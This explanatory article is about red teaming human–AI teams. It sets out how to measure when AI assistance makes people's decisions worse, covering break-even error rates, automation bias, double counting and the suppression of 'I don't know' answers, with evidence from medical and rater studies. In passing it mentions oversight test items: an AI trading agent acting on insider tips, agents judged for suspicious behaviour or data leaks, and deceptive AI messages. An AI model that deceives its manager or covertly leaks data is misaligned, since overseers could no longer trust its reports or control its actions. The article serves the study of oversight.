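# Red teaming human–AI teams: how to find the situations in which AI assistance makes decisions worse

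## What does it mean for AI assistance to make a decision worse?

Red teaming a human–AI team means deliberately searching for situations in which a person makes worse decisions with an AI system's help than without it. Doctors, radiographers and people who check the output of other AI systems now work with software that offers an answer, a ranking or a warning but leaves the final decision to them. Developers usually test such software alone, on questions with known answers. These tests measure how often the software is right, but not how its errors affect the person's judgement.

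In the dermatology experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer unaided, then saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their original choice. Physicians scored 70.8% unaided and 82.6% with the AI's help, while the AI scored about 86% on the pool from which the questions were drawn. But on 48 occasions a physician who had chosen the right answer then saw a wrong one from the AI, and on 17 of them the physician gave up the right answer, making a mistake they had avoided on their own. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one cited passage seemed to support the wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where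 none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which wrong answers came with convincing citations.

### Degradation and shortfall

An evaluator can measure the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI on the same set of cases. There is *degradation* in a given context if people with AI assistance decide worse than the same kind of people without it. There is a *shortfall* if the human–AI team does worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone. Degradation always implies a shortfall, because a team that does worse than the unaided human also does worse than the better of the two. But a shortfall can occur without degradation, as it did in the dermatology experiment as a whole. Physicians with AI assistance scored 82.6%, well above their score alone but a few points below the AI's.

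Other writers use different terms for the same comparisons. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses "augmentation" when assistance improves human decisions, "impairment" when it degrades them, and "complementarity" when the assisted human beats both the human and the AI alone. MIT Sloan calls this last outcome "synergy". A finding of no synergy is evidence of a shortfall at most. It does not show that the AI made people's decisions worse, and the AI may have improved them considerably. A shortfall is a reason to ask whether the AI should decide some cases by itself, while degradation is a reason to withhold the AI in that context. An organisation can tell which problem it has only by running an experiment that tests the human alone, the AI alone and the assisted human. MIT Sloan recommends such experiments, with randomisation, because organisations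 tend to overestimate the systems they already use.

Even in theory, an AI's own score is a poor guide to whether it makes a person's decisions worse. Amin and colleagues define the value of a source of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that an ideal user could get from it. An AI therefore adds the value of its information and the person's combined, minus the value of the person's information alone. An AI that mostly repeats what a doctor already knows can score very well and add almost nothing. An ideal user could never lose by seeing more information, because they could always ignore it. Real users combine the two sources imperfectly, and in this model assistance does harm exactly when the resulting loss exceeds what the AI adds.

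Measuring whether AI assistance made a decision worse is hard because nobody can judge the same case fresh twice. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians for an unaided answer first and an assisted one second, which shows when an individual physician changed their answer. But they had no comparison group of physicians who reconsidered without AI, so some of the improvement may come from a second look at the question.

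The alternative is to give the same cases to different people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did this with 416 raters and tasks that matter for overseeing AI systems. In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and then reported to its manager. According to the reference answer, the report was not deceptive because it disclosed the tips. All three unaided raters got this right. Three others saw candidate answers from an AI, one of which argued that the agent was trying to hide the true basis for the trade, and all three called the report deceptive. This design can show that the assistance caused the difference only if raters are randomly assigned to conditions. Shi and colleagues ran their conditions as separate studies, and random assignment between them was not established.

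### The break-even error rate

Assistance can help on some cases and hurt on others, so it is useful to split its effect by whether the AI is right:

change in accuracy = P(AI right) × (change when the AI is right) + P(AI wrong) × (change when the AI is wrong)

Write *e* for the AI's error rate in the context, *G* for the accuracy people gain when the AI is right, and *L* for the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. The change is then (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*. Assistance makes no difference on balance when the two parts cancel, that is, when (1 − *e*)*G* = *eL*. Moving the terms in *e* to one side gives *G* = *e*(*G* + *L*), and so

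break-even error rate = *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the AI errs more often than this, assistance lowers overall accuracy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people working alone score 80%, both on cases the AI would get right and on cases it would get wrong. The AI is right on 85% of cases. With its help, people score 90% when it is right and 45% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 45 = 83.25%, an improvement of 3.25 points, but their accuracy on the cases where the AI errs falls by 35 points. Because assistance adds 10 points when the AI is right and subtracts 35 when it is wrong, the break-even error rate is 10/45, or about 22%. The AI's average error rate of 15% is well below that.

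Even if the average is below the threshold, some contexts may be above it. Suppose four-fifths of these cases are routine and one-fifth are unusual, and the AI errs on 10% of the routine cases and 35% of the unusual ones.

| Invented context | Share of cases | AI error rate | People alone | People with AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 10% | 80% | 85.5% | +5.5 |
| Unusual | 20% | 35% | 80% | 74.25% | −5.75 |
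| All cases | 100% | 15% | 80% | 83.25% | +3.25 |

On routine cases, the team falls short of the AI's own 90% but beats the unaided person. On unusual cases, people would do better with the AI switched off. An evaluation that reported only the bottom row would miss this degradation.

Published results allow the same calculation. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. The reported differences imply that right advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 5.3, so the break-even error rate is roughly 51%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-ray images, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 4.8 for all participants, which gives a break-even rate of about 74%. For students alone,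 the figures were 13.0 and 9.6, which gives about 58%. These rates are all far higher than the 22% in the invented example. They are also averages over each whole study, which suggests that degradation is most likely to be found in situations where the AI errs unusually often or people defer to it unusually easily.

The unaided baseline has to come from the same cases as the assisted score, because questions that the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In data from Shi and colleagues, unaided committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of all questions but on only 36.7% of those that one of the AI models got wrong. Committees who saw candidate answers from that model scored 20.6% on those same questions, a loss of about 16 points. Using the overall average as the baseline would have overstated the loss as about 42 points.

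Leaving out the unaided condition causes a different error. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were shown was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the 37-point drop is the difference in accuracy between good and bad advice, which is *G* and *L* added together. It doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

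The gain and the loss may also change with the error rate, since people who notice mistakes rely on a system less, though they may not reduce their reliance enough. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports earlier findings that people may keep depending on an automated aid that is right less than about three-quarters of the time, even though they would do better to ignore it.

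Finally, accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight. With AI assistance, physicians in the dermatology experiment corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. If each new mistake were five times as harmful as each corrected one, the assistance would have done slightly more harm than good. The same decomposition works with expected harm in place of accuracy, but it requires an estimate of how bad each mistake is.

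### Why the context is the unit to test

A *context* here is the combination of case, AI output, person and working conditions in which someone makes a decision. Each of these can change a term in the formula. Unusual cases raise the AI's error rate. The form of the output affects how readily people accept it, as the physicians' response to apparently supportive citations suggests. Students lost twice as many points to wrong advice as the X-ray study's participants did overall. Working conditions also matter. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), the balance between two kinds of error differed significantly only when the task was simple and the participant was interrupted.

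There is therefore no single break-even error rate for a model or a profession. A system that helps a specialist with a common complaint in the morning can mislead a trainee with a rare one at night.

An evaluator needs to describe contexts in terms that someone could recognise before the right answer is known, such as a case involving a rare disease, a junior doctor and a confident AI answer with citations. "Cases where the AI is wrong" is not a useful description, even though most of the damage occurs in those cases, because nobody knows at the time which cases they are. Whether to offer assistance in a given context depends on how often the AI errs in that context and on what people do when it errs.

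Assistance can also fail to help when the AI is right. Shi and colleagues describe a question about a Danish film director that an AI system had answered correctly. Its interface split the problem into smaller questions and filled in some of the answers, but did not show raters the final one. Three raters each relied on a different pre-filled fact, and each named a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found the right one. In such cases the gain *G* can be negative, and assistance may then do harm at any error rate.

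### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) recounts an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had only their instruments responded better than those using it. A study from the same line of research, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared performance on identical events with and without an aid. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, but did modestly better than people without it on events that it handled correctly.

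The errors take two forms. An *error of commission* is doing something harmful, such as following a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it. An *error of omission* is failing to do something required, often because the system gave no prompt. The prescribing experiment found both. Participants acted on false alerts, and when the software did not flag a dangerous prescription, they missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alerts. Evaluators therefore have to count silence as an AI output, because they would overlook every omission if they examined only the advice on the screen.

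Automation bias is people's tendency to defer too readily to automated systems, and degradation is a worsening of their decisions. Either can occur without the other. Someone who defers blindly to a system that is nearly always right will usually make better decisions than they did without it. The raters who went looking for a Danish director did worse even though they never saw the AI's answer and so couldn't have deferred to it.

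### Three ways of looking for failures

*Red teaming* means deliberately looking for inputs or situations that make a system fail. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. With AI systems, testers typically write prompts that might draw out false or dangerous output, and they judge that output without observing how it affects a user's decisions.

An *uplift study* is an experiment that measures what an AI system adds by comparing people who have it with people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that organisations use "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) has used it to mean help with harmful real-world tasks. "Uplift" implies an improvement, but the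 same experimental design can detect a decline just as well.

*Human reliability analysis* is the part of nuclear risk assessment that identifies human errors and estimates their probability. Analysts work out which operator actions an accident sequence depends on, then look for conditions that would make the wrong action likely, such as a misleading instrument, an unfamiliar course of events or a heavy workload. The field developed around control rooms, but a trained operator who has good reason to trust a faulty instrument is in much the same position as a physician reading a wrong but well-cited answer from an AI.

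## How often does assistance lower performance, and on which cases?

AI assistance usually improves people's decisions when results are averaged over a whole experiment. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest review of the evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. To compare results on different scales, the reviewers converted each one to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

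On average in these experiments, people with AI assistance did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, assistance raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

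The shortfall came from experiments in which the AI outperformed people. Teams in those experiments scored well below the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though well above people alone (0.74). In experiments where people outperformed the AI, teams scored higher than people alone (0.46). The researchers who ran the fake-review experiment also had people classify pictures of birds, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which shows that an AI can help people who are more accurate than it is.

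The type of task also made a statistically significant difference. When participants chose between fixed options, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19), but it rests on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero.

These results do not show how often assistance does harm. They varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the variation in the comparison with people alone reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Each result is also an average over all the cases in an experimental condition. An experiment like the earlier invented example, with its routine and unusual cases, would be pooled as a gain of 3.25 points, which would hide the loss on unusual cases.

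### When the model is wrong

To find that loss, an evaluator has to sort the cases by whether the AI was right. Shi and colleagues did this for 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them about checking the behaviour or output of AI systems. For each question, they collected three unaided answers from online workers and three under each of two forms of assistance, for a total of 35,613 answers. They treated each set of three as a committee and counted the most common answer as its decision.

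The first form of assistance, Top-N, showed raters up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order. Each answer came with a short rationale but not the model's confidence. The second, iterative subtask delegation, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to split the question into smaller ones. The interface filled in the answers that the model gave consistently and left the remaining questions to the rater.

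| | Top-N (Sonnet) | Subtask delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Committee accuracy, assisted | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was wrong | −16.1 points | −14.4 points |
| Model's error rate | about 35% | about 37% |
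| Break-even error rate | about 31% | about 44% |

The last row is calculated as *G* / (*G* + *L*), which gives 7.3 / (7.3 + 16.1), or 31%, for Top-N and 11.5 / (11.5 + 14.4), or 44%, for subtask delegation. Overall accuracy fell slightly with Sonnet because its error rate was above its threshold, and rose with Gemini because its error rate was below. Weighting the gains and losses by how often each model was right gives −0.8 and +2.0 points, the same as the observed changes.

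Although these overall changes are small, committees with Top-N assistance were right much less often when Sonnet was wrong. Out of every 100 questions, unaided committees correctly answered about 13 that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 7 for committees with Top-N assistance. If the purpose of human review is to catch the model's mistakes, this drop matters more than the overall score.

The loss occurred even when the model listed the right answer. In some Top-N questions, the model's first choice was wrong but another listed candidate was correct. Among raters who picked a listed candidate on these questions, only 11% chose the correct one in the dataset on deceptive messages, and 16% in the dataset on users' preferences between chatbot replies.

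The effect also differed greatly between datasets. The next table covers the 3,163 questions that the researchers held out for testing.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Unaided | Top-N | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Aware | Bias questions based on legislation and medical sources | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent is acting suspiciously | about 61% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
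| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
| CulturalBench | Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Attune | Which of two chatbot replies a user preferred | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| SafeAgent | Whether a robot should carry out a household task | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| FACTS | Factual questions that call for web search | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% |

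Each method lowered accuracy on three of the eight datasets, mostly by a few points. Over all 3,957 questions, the largest loss was 26.3 points, on FACTS with Top-N, and the largest gains were more than 30 points, on Diff-Aware with both methods. Unaided raters did badly on Diff-Aware and the models did well, so raters had much to gain from following the advice.

On SafeAgent, assistance barely changed average accuracy, but it raised accuracy on safe plans and lowered it on unsafe ones. When a detailed plan was unsafe, unaided committees were right 89.7% of the time, versus 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation. An evaluator who cares more about dangerous plans than about needless refusals would count both methods as harmful here.

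### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues could not establish that raters were randomly assigned, so their comparisons are observational. Some groups were also small: only 11 people made the unaided judgements on SafeAgent, and only 13 made those on Diff-Aware. Each method also used a different model, so differences in the results could come from either the method or the model.

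Another problem with the break-even calculation is that it counts the model as right or wrong based on the answer it gave when tested alone, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On FACTS, for example, Sonnet alone scored 81%, but it could search the web, and the version that advised raters could not. Top-N lowered raters' accuracy by 27 points. Losses on the 19% of questions that Sonnet got wrong could explain at most 19 of those points, so raters must also have lost accuracy on questions that Sonnet answered correctly with search, presumably because the advice they saw was worse. Unaided raters may have searched the web, but nobody recorded whether they did.

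The calculation also depends on whether raters decide alone or in committees. On CulturalBench, Top-N raised the accuracy of individual raters from 60.2% to 66.9%, but raised committee accuracy by less than a point. Voting removes mistakes that raters make separately, so committees already had much of the benefit without assistance. Raters who see the same wrong advice tend to make the same mistake, which a vote cannot remove. For individual raters, with each dataset weighted equally, the gains and losses imply break-even error rates of about 46% for Top-N and 62% for subtask delegation. A hospital where one doctor decides could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same AI than one where three doctors vote.

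Committees of unequal size can also make assistance look worse than it is. An early version of the FACTS data had about seven unaided responses per question and about three assisted ones, which gave the unaided committees an advantage unrelated to the AI. The researchers removed the extra responses, and the losses on FACTS in the table above remain.

Some apparent harm also came from doubtful reference answers. The researchers ranked every question by how much assistance had changed raters' answers, then read some of the most extreme ones. In one, assisted raters had agreed with the model that an AI agent was behaving suspiciously. The reference answer counted them as wrong, but the transcript showed that the agent had leaked data. The reference answer apparently recorded whether the agent's hidden task succeeded, not whether the agent behaved suspiciously. Any search for the worst cases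 will also collect mislabelled ones, so someone has to read the cases it finds.

### Harm that an average concealed

Sorting cases by whether the AI was right shows that wrong advice does damage, but not whose decisions it makes worse. A re-analysis of a British mammography trial shows how evaluators can investigate this. In the original trial, Taylor and colleagues asked 50 professionals to read 180 mammograms twice, once with software that marked suspicious areas and once without, in random order. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. The software made no significant difference to sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers recalled for further tests, or to specificity, the share of healthy patients they did not recall. Taylor and colleagues also found no evidence that it affected able and less able readers differently.

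Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. They scored each cancer's difficulty, *d*, as the share of readers who missed it without the software, and each reader's ability, *s*, as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who recalls 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy patients scores 0.6, and one who recalls patients at random scores zero.

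They then fitted two regression models to the readings of the 60 cancers. One estimated the probability that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d* without the software, and the other estimated the same probability with it. Both models could include curves and interactions, so that the effect of difficulty could depend on ability. A stepwise procedure kept only the terms that improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The estimated effect of the software is the difference between the two:

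impact(*d*, *s*) = P(recall with software) − P(recall without software)

The researchers plotted this difference for every combination of *d* and *s*. The software appeared to help most readers on easier cancers and hinder the best readers on harder ones. To check this pattern against the raw data, they split the readers and the cancers where the effect seemed to change sign. The 44 less able readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with the software (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most able readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with it (3.4 to 25.7).

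The 14.5-point loss had little effect on average sensitivity because it applied to only six readers and 15 cancers, which make up 90 of the 3,000 combinations of reader and cancer, or 3%. It lowered the average by about 0.4 points, while the small gain applied to 66% of the combinations and raised the average by about 1.1 points. A trial that tests only for an overall difference is unlikely to detect either effect.

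The finding is a lead that still needs confirming. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing the map, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. Some of the six best readers probably ranked so high partly because they were lucky in the unaided session, and that luck would not carry over to the session with the software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because ability scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the *p*-value was 0.08, so the data do not rule it out. The choice of difficult cancers works in the opposite direction, because some of them were probably missed unusually often in the unaided session and would have been detected more often in any second reading. A new trial with dividing lines fixed in advance could settle the matter.

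It is also unclear whether wrong marks caused the harm. The software correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, which fits that explanation. But the researchers found no significant effect among either the correctly marked cancers or the others when they analyzed the two groups separately.

An earlier study by the same team, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), tested the effect of the software's mistakes more directly. It used 60 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers who used the software recalled 52% of the cancers, while 19 who worked without it recalled 68%. The gap was widest for cancers where the software had placed no marks, with 21% recalled by readers using the software and 46% by those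 without it. Where it had marked only the wrong places, the figures were 53% and 66%.

The researchers could not randomise the readers, because they added the unaided group only after seeing how badly the aided group had done. The unaided group also did better on cancers that the software had marked correctly (90% against 81%). That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the unaided readers may have been more skilled or more willing to recall patients. If such differences explain the whole 9-point gap, the loss caused by the software falls from 13 points to about 4 on wrongly marked cancers, and from 25 points to about 16 on unmarked ones, which is still substantial.

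Some readers who used the software seem not to have noticed how many cancers it missed. Of the ten who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the usual proportion, and five found its marks more useful than before.

### Planted errors

Researchers can write wrong advice themselves, rather than wait for a system to fail, and randomly assign who receives it. Random assignment removes doubt about whether the groups were comparable.

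*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of physicians in Pakistan who had trained in the use of AI, which ran from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

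According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group given error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 points. The newsletter also reports a reduction of 14 points, which is not the simple difference. The mistakes affected three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the affected cases was about 23 points.

That is a large effect for physicians who had been taught to check the AI and were free to ignore it. But no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show that AI assistance lowered performance. If unaided physicians would have scored 70%, for example, even the group given flawed advice did better than it would have without AI.

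The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the researchers first showed radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions to establish trust, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. The gap was about 60 points for both groups but 37 points for very experienced readers, so experience gave some protection.

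Evidence with an unaided baseline is harder to find. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, physicians diagnosed real cases of rare blood disease before and after seeing a model's answer. When the answer was biased, their second attempt often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The confidence interval for the effect runs from an odds ratio of 6 to more than 5,000, so its size is essentially unknown.

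Wrong advice does not always have much effect. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score educational videos, then showed them an AI's scores and let them revise their own. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with clear errors. Raters flagged the planted errors 44% of the time, but they changed only 21% of their own scores on those items, and about a sixth of those changes moved towards the planted error. Committing to a score first may have protected them, and so may the instructions to verify the AI's scores and not copy them. The experiment had no control group, so it cannot show which did.

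### From severity to prevalence

All these experiments contain far more AI errors than their designers would expect in ordinary use, because an experiment with few errors would need many more participants. Planting errors lets researchers measure how much damage wrong advice does in a given context, but not how often that context occurs.

The effect of unmarked cancers on average sensitivity depends on how common they are. In the set of mammograms that Alberdi and colleagues assembled, the software left 9 of 30 cancers unmarked. If assistance lowered sensitivity by 25 points on each of those, it lowered the average by 7.5 points. In the original trial, each set of 60 mammograms contained about 20 cancers, and the software left only one or two unmarked. The same loss on those cancers would lower average sensitivity by about 2 points, because unmarked cancers were about a quarter as common.

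The high error rates in the data from Shi and colleagues also result partly from how they chose datasets. They accepted only those on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model would have left people little to correct. On easier work, assistance could lower performance just as much when the model's answer is wrong and still clearly help overall.

Naturally occurring errors give a better idea of frequency. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists who used AMIE usually caught these errors, and their assessments contained fewer mistakes overall. At that error rate, even the 23-point gap estimated from the physician trial would lower average performance by only about 1.5 points, compared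 with 11.6 points when half the cases contained errors. But cardiologists could report only the fabrications they noticed, which are the ones least likely to have misled them.

The severity of the harm seen in experiments may not carry over to practice either. People who meet many errors in a short session may become suspicious and resist advice that they would accept from a system that rarely fails. Researchers also choose which errors to plant. Dong and colleagues kept only those that raters could verify from the video. An error that users cannot check could do more damage. To estimate the total harm from a context, an evaluator would need to measure how it affects decisions when the errors are realistic, and count how often that context arises in a representative sample of ordinary work.

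## Why do people decide worse with help than without it?

An evaluator cannot test every context, so it helps to know what makes AI assistance harmful in some of them. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might decide worse with assistance than without it. Each predicts harm in different cases and working conditions, which suggests where to test.

### Double counting

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 50 of the sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. A doctor who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at 50 in 140, or 36%. If she treats only patients who are more likely than not to be ill, she treats nobody and is wrong about the 100 who are sick.

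Now she has an AI that detects the same shadow and flags every X-ray that shows it. The flag adds nothing to what she has seen, but she takes it for an independent second opinion. The shadow is five times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones, so seeing it correctly raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 5:9. She then multiplies by five again for the flag, which gives 25:9, or 74%. As a result, she treats all 140 patients with the shadow, 90 of them needlessly, and still misses the 50 sick patients without it, so her errors rise from 100 to 140.

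Economists use the term correlation neglect for this mistake of treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues built their model of human–AI collaboration around it. The model takes the value of the AI's information and subtracts a behavioural penalty, which is the loss from using that information imperfectly. In the X-ray example, the value is zero and the penalty is 40 extra errors. The model has four regimes: augmentation, where the person does better with the AI; impairment, where the person does worse with it; complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone; and automation, where the AI does best by itself, even if it also improves the person's decisions.

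To work out which regime applies, Amin and colleagues suppose that the person and the AI each estimate a quantity from a common pool of small pieces of evidence, or cues. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and it grows with the number of cues. Write *k* for the precision of what the person knew before looking at the case, *h* for that of the person's evidence and *a* for that of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

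1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *k* + *h* + *a*

The first term is the error the person would have if the two sources were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. Without the AI, the person's error is 1/(*k* + *h*). The AI always helps if the overlap is below one half, but above one half it does harm until its precision exceeds (*k* + *h*)(2λ − 1).

The next table shows the results of these formulas when *k* and *h* are both 1 and the overlap is 70%. Each effect is a percentage of the person's unaided error.

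| AI's precision | Value of its information | Behavioural penalty | Effect on the person | Best decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.6% worse | Person alone |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 2.8% worse | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 8.1% | 5.9% | 2.2% better | Person with AI |
| 1.4 | 16.7% | 9.4% | 7.3% better | AI alone |

Between the first row and the second, the AI becomes three times as precise, but the person's decisions get worse. An ideal user would make better decisions with the more precise AI. This person gives the AI more weight as it improves, but most of its advice rests on evidence they have already counted. Only a much better AI adds enough new evidence to make up for this double counting.

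The harm in this example comes from AIs much weaker than the person. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, applies the idea to yes-or-no questions. If both answers are equally likely in advance, its formulas imply that double counting lowers average accuracy only when the AI is less capable than the person. If one answer is rare, as in the X-ray example, an equally capable AI can also do harm. The overlap also has to be large for double counting to do harm, and often it isn't. In data on people answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot, Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at about 20% for mathematics, 4% for physics and roughly zero for moral reasoning.

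Radiologists and image-reading software share much more evidence, since both look at the same picture. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probability of each abnormality. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy. They became more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and less accurate when its estimate was uncertain. They also became less accurate on cases where, unaided, they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

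The researchers then compared several models of how radiologists revise their opinions. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, although the two shared some of the same evidence. This second mistake can move an opinion in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint mark and thinks it suspicious, and the AI, using the same mark, estimates a 30% chance of a rare abnormality. That looks alarmingly high for something rare, but the radiologist may have reason to be reassured that the estimate is no higher. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own, whereas accounting for the shared evidence would have led them to lower it.

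Agarwal and colleagues also identified the cases in which double counting should push radiologists the wrong way. In those cases, the radiologists' estimates moved 0.042 further from the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1; the average distance across the experiment was 0.22. Distrust of the AI alone would not produce this pattern. However, the right answer was the pooled opinion of five specialists, not a confirmed diagnosis, and the researchers did not preregister the model comparison.

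Double counting therefore risks making decisions worse when the person and the AI read the same scan or document, the AI adds little information of its own, and its middling estimate looks like confirmation of the person's view.

### Lost restraint

People who are unsure can decline to answer, order another test or ask a colleague. An AI that always offers an answer may make them less likely to do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used would almost always be wrong. They randomly assigned participants to work with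 or without the model's advice.

In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it did so 3% of the time. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, participants who had no money at stake got 27.5% of questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that also measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it.

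Some participants also earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The next table shows the results of the experiment in which participants saw a reminder of this rule at every question. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and declined questions.

| Condition | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
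| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

With no money at stake, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of right answers fell by 17 points, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell by 30. The second drop doesn't show up in an accuracy score, which counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Under the payment rule, participants without AI would lose about half a cent per question on average, and those with it would lose about 6 cents.

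Payment helped a little in this experiment. With it, participants consulted the AI 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and answered more accurately when they had access to the AI. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The last experiment displayed the advice automatically, with much the same results. Without payment, seeing the advice reduced the share of declined answers from 35% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no evidence that it did.

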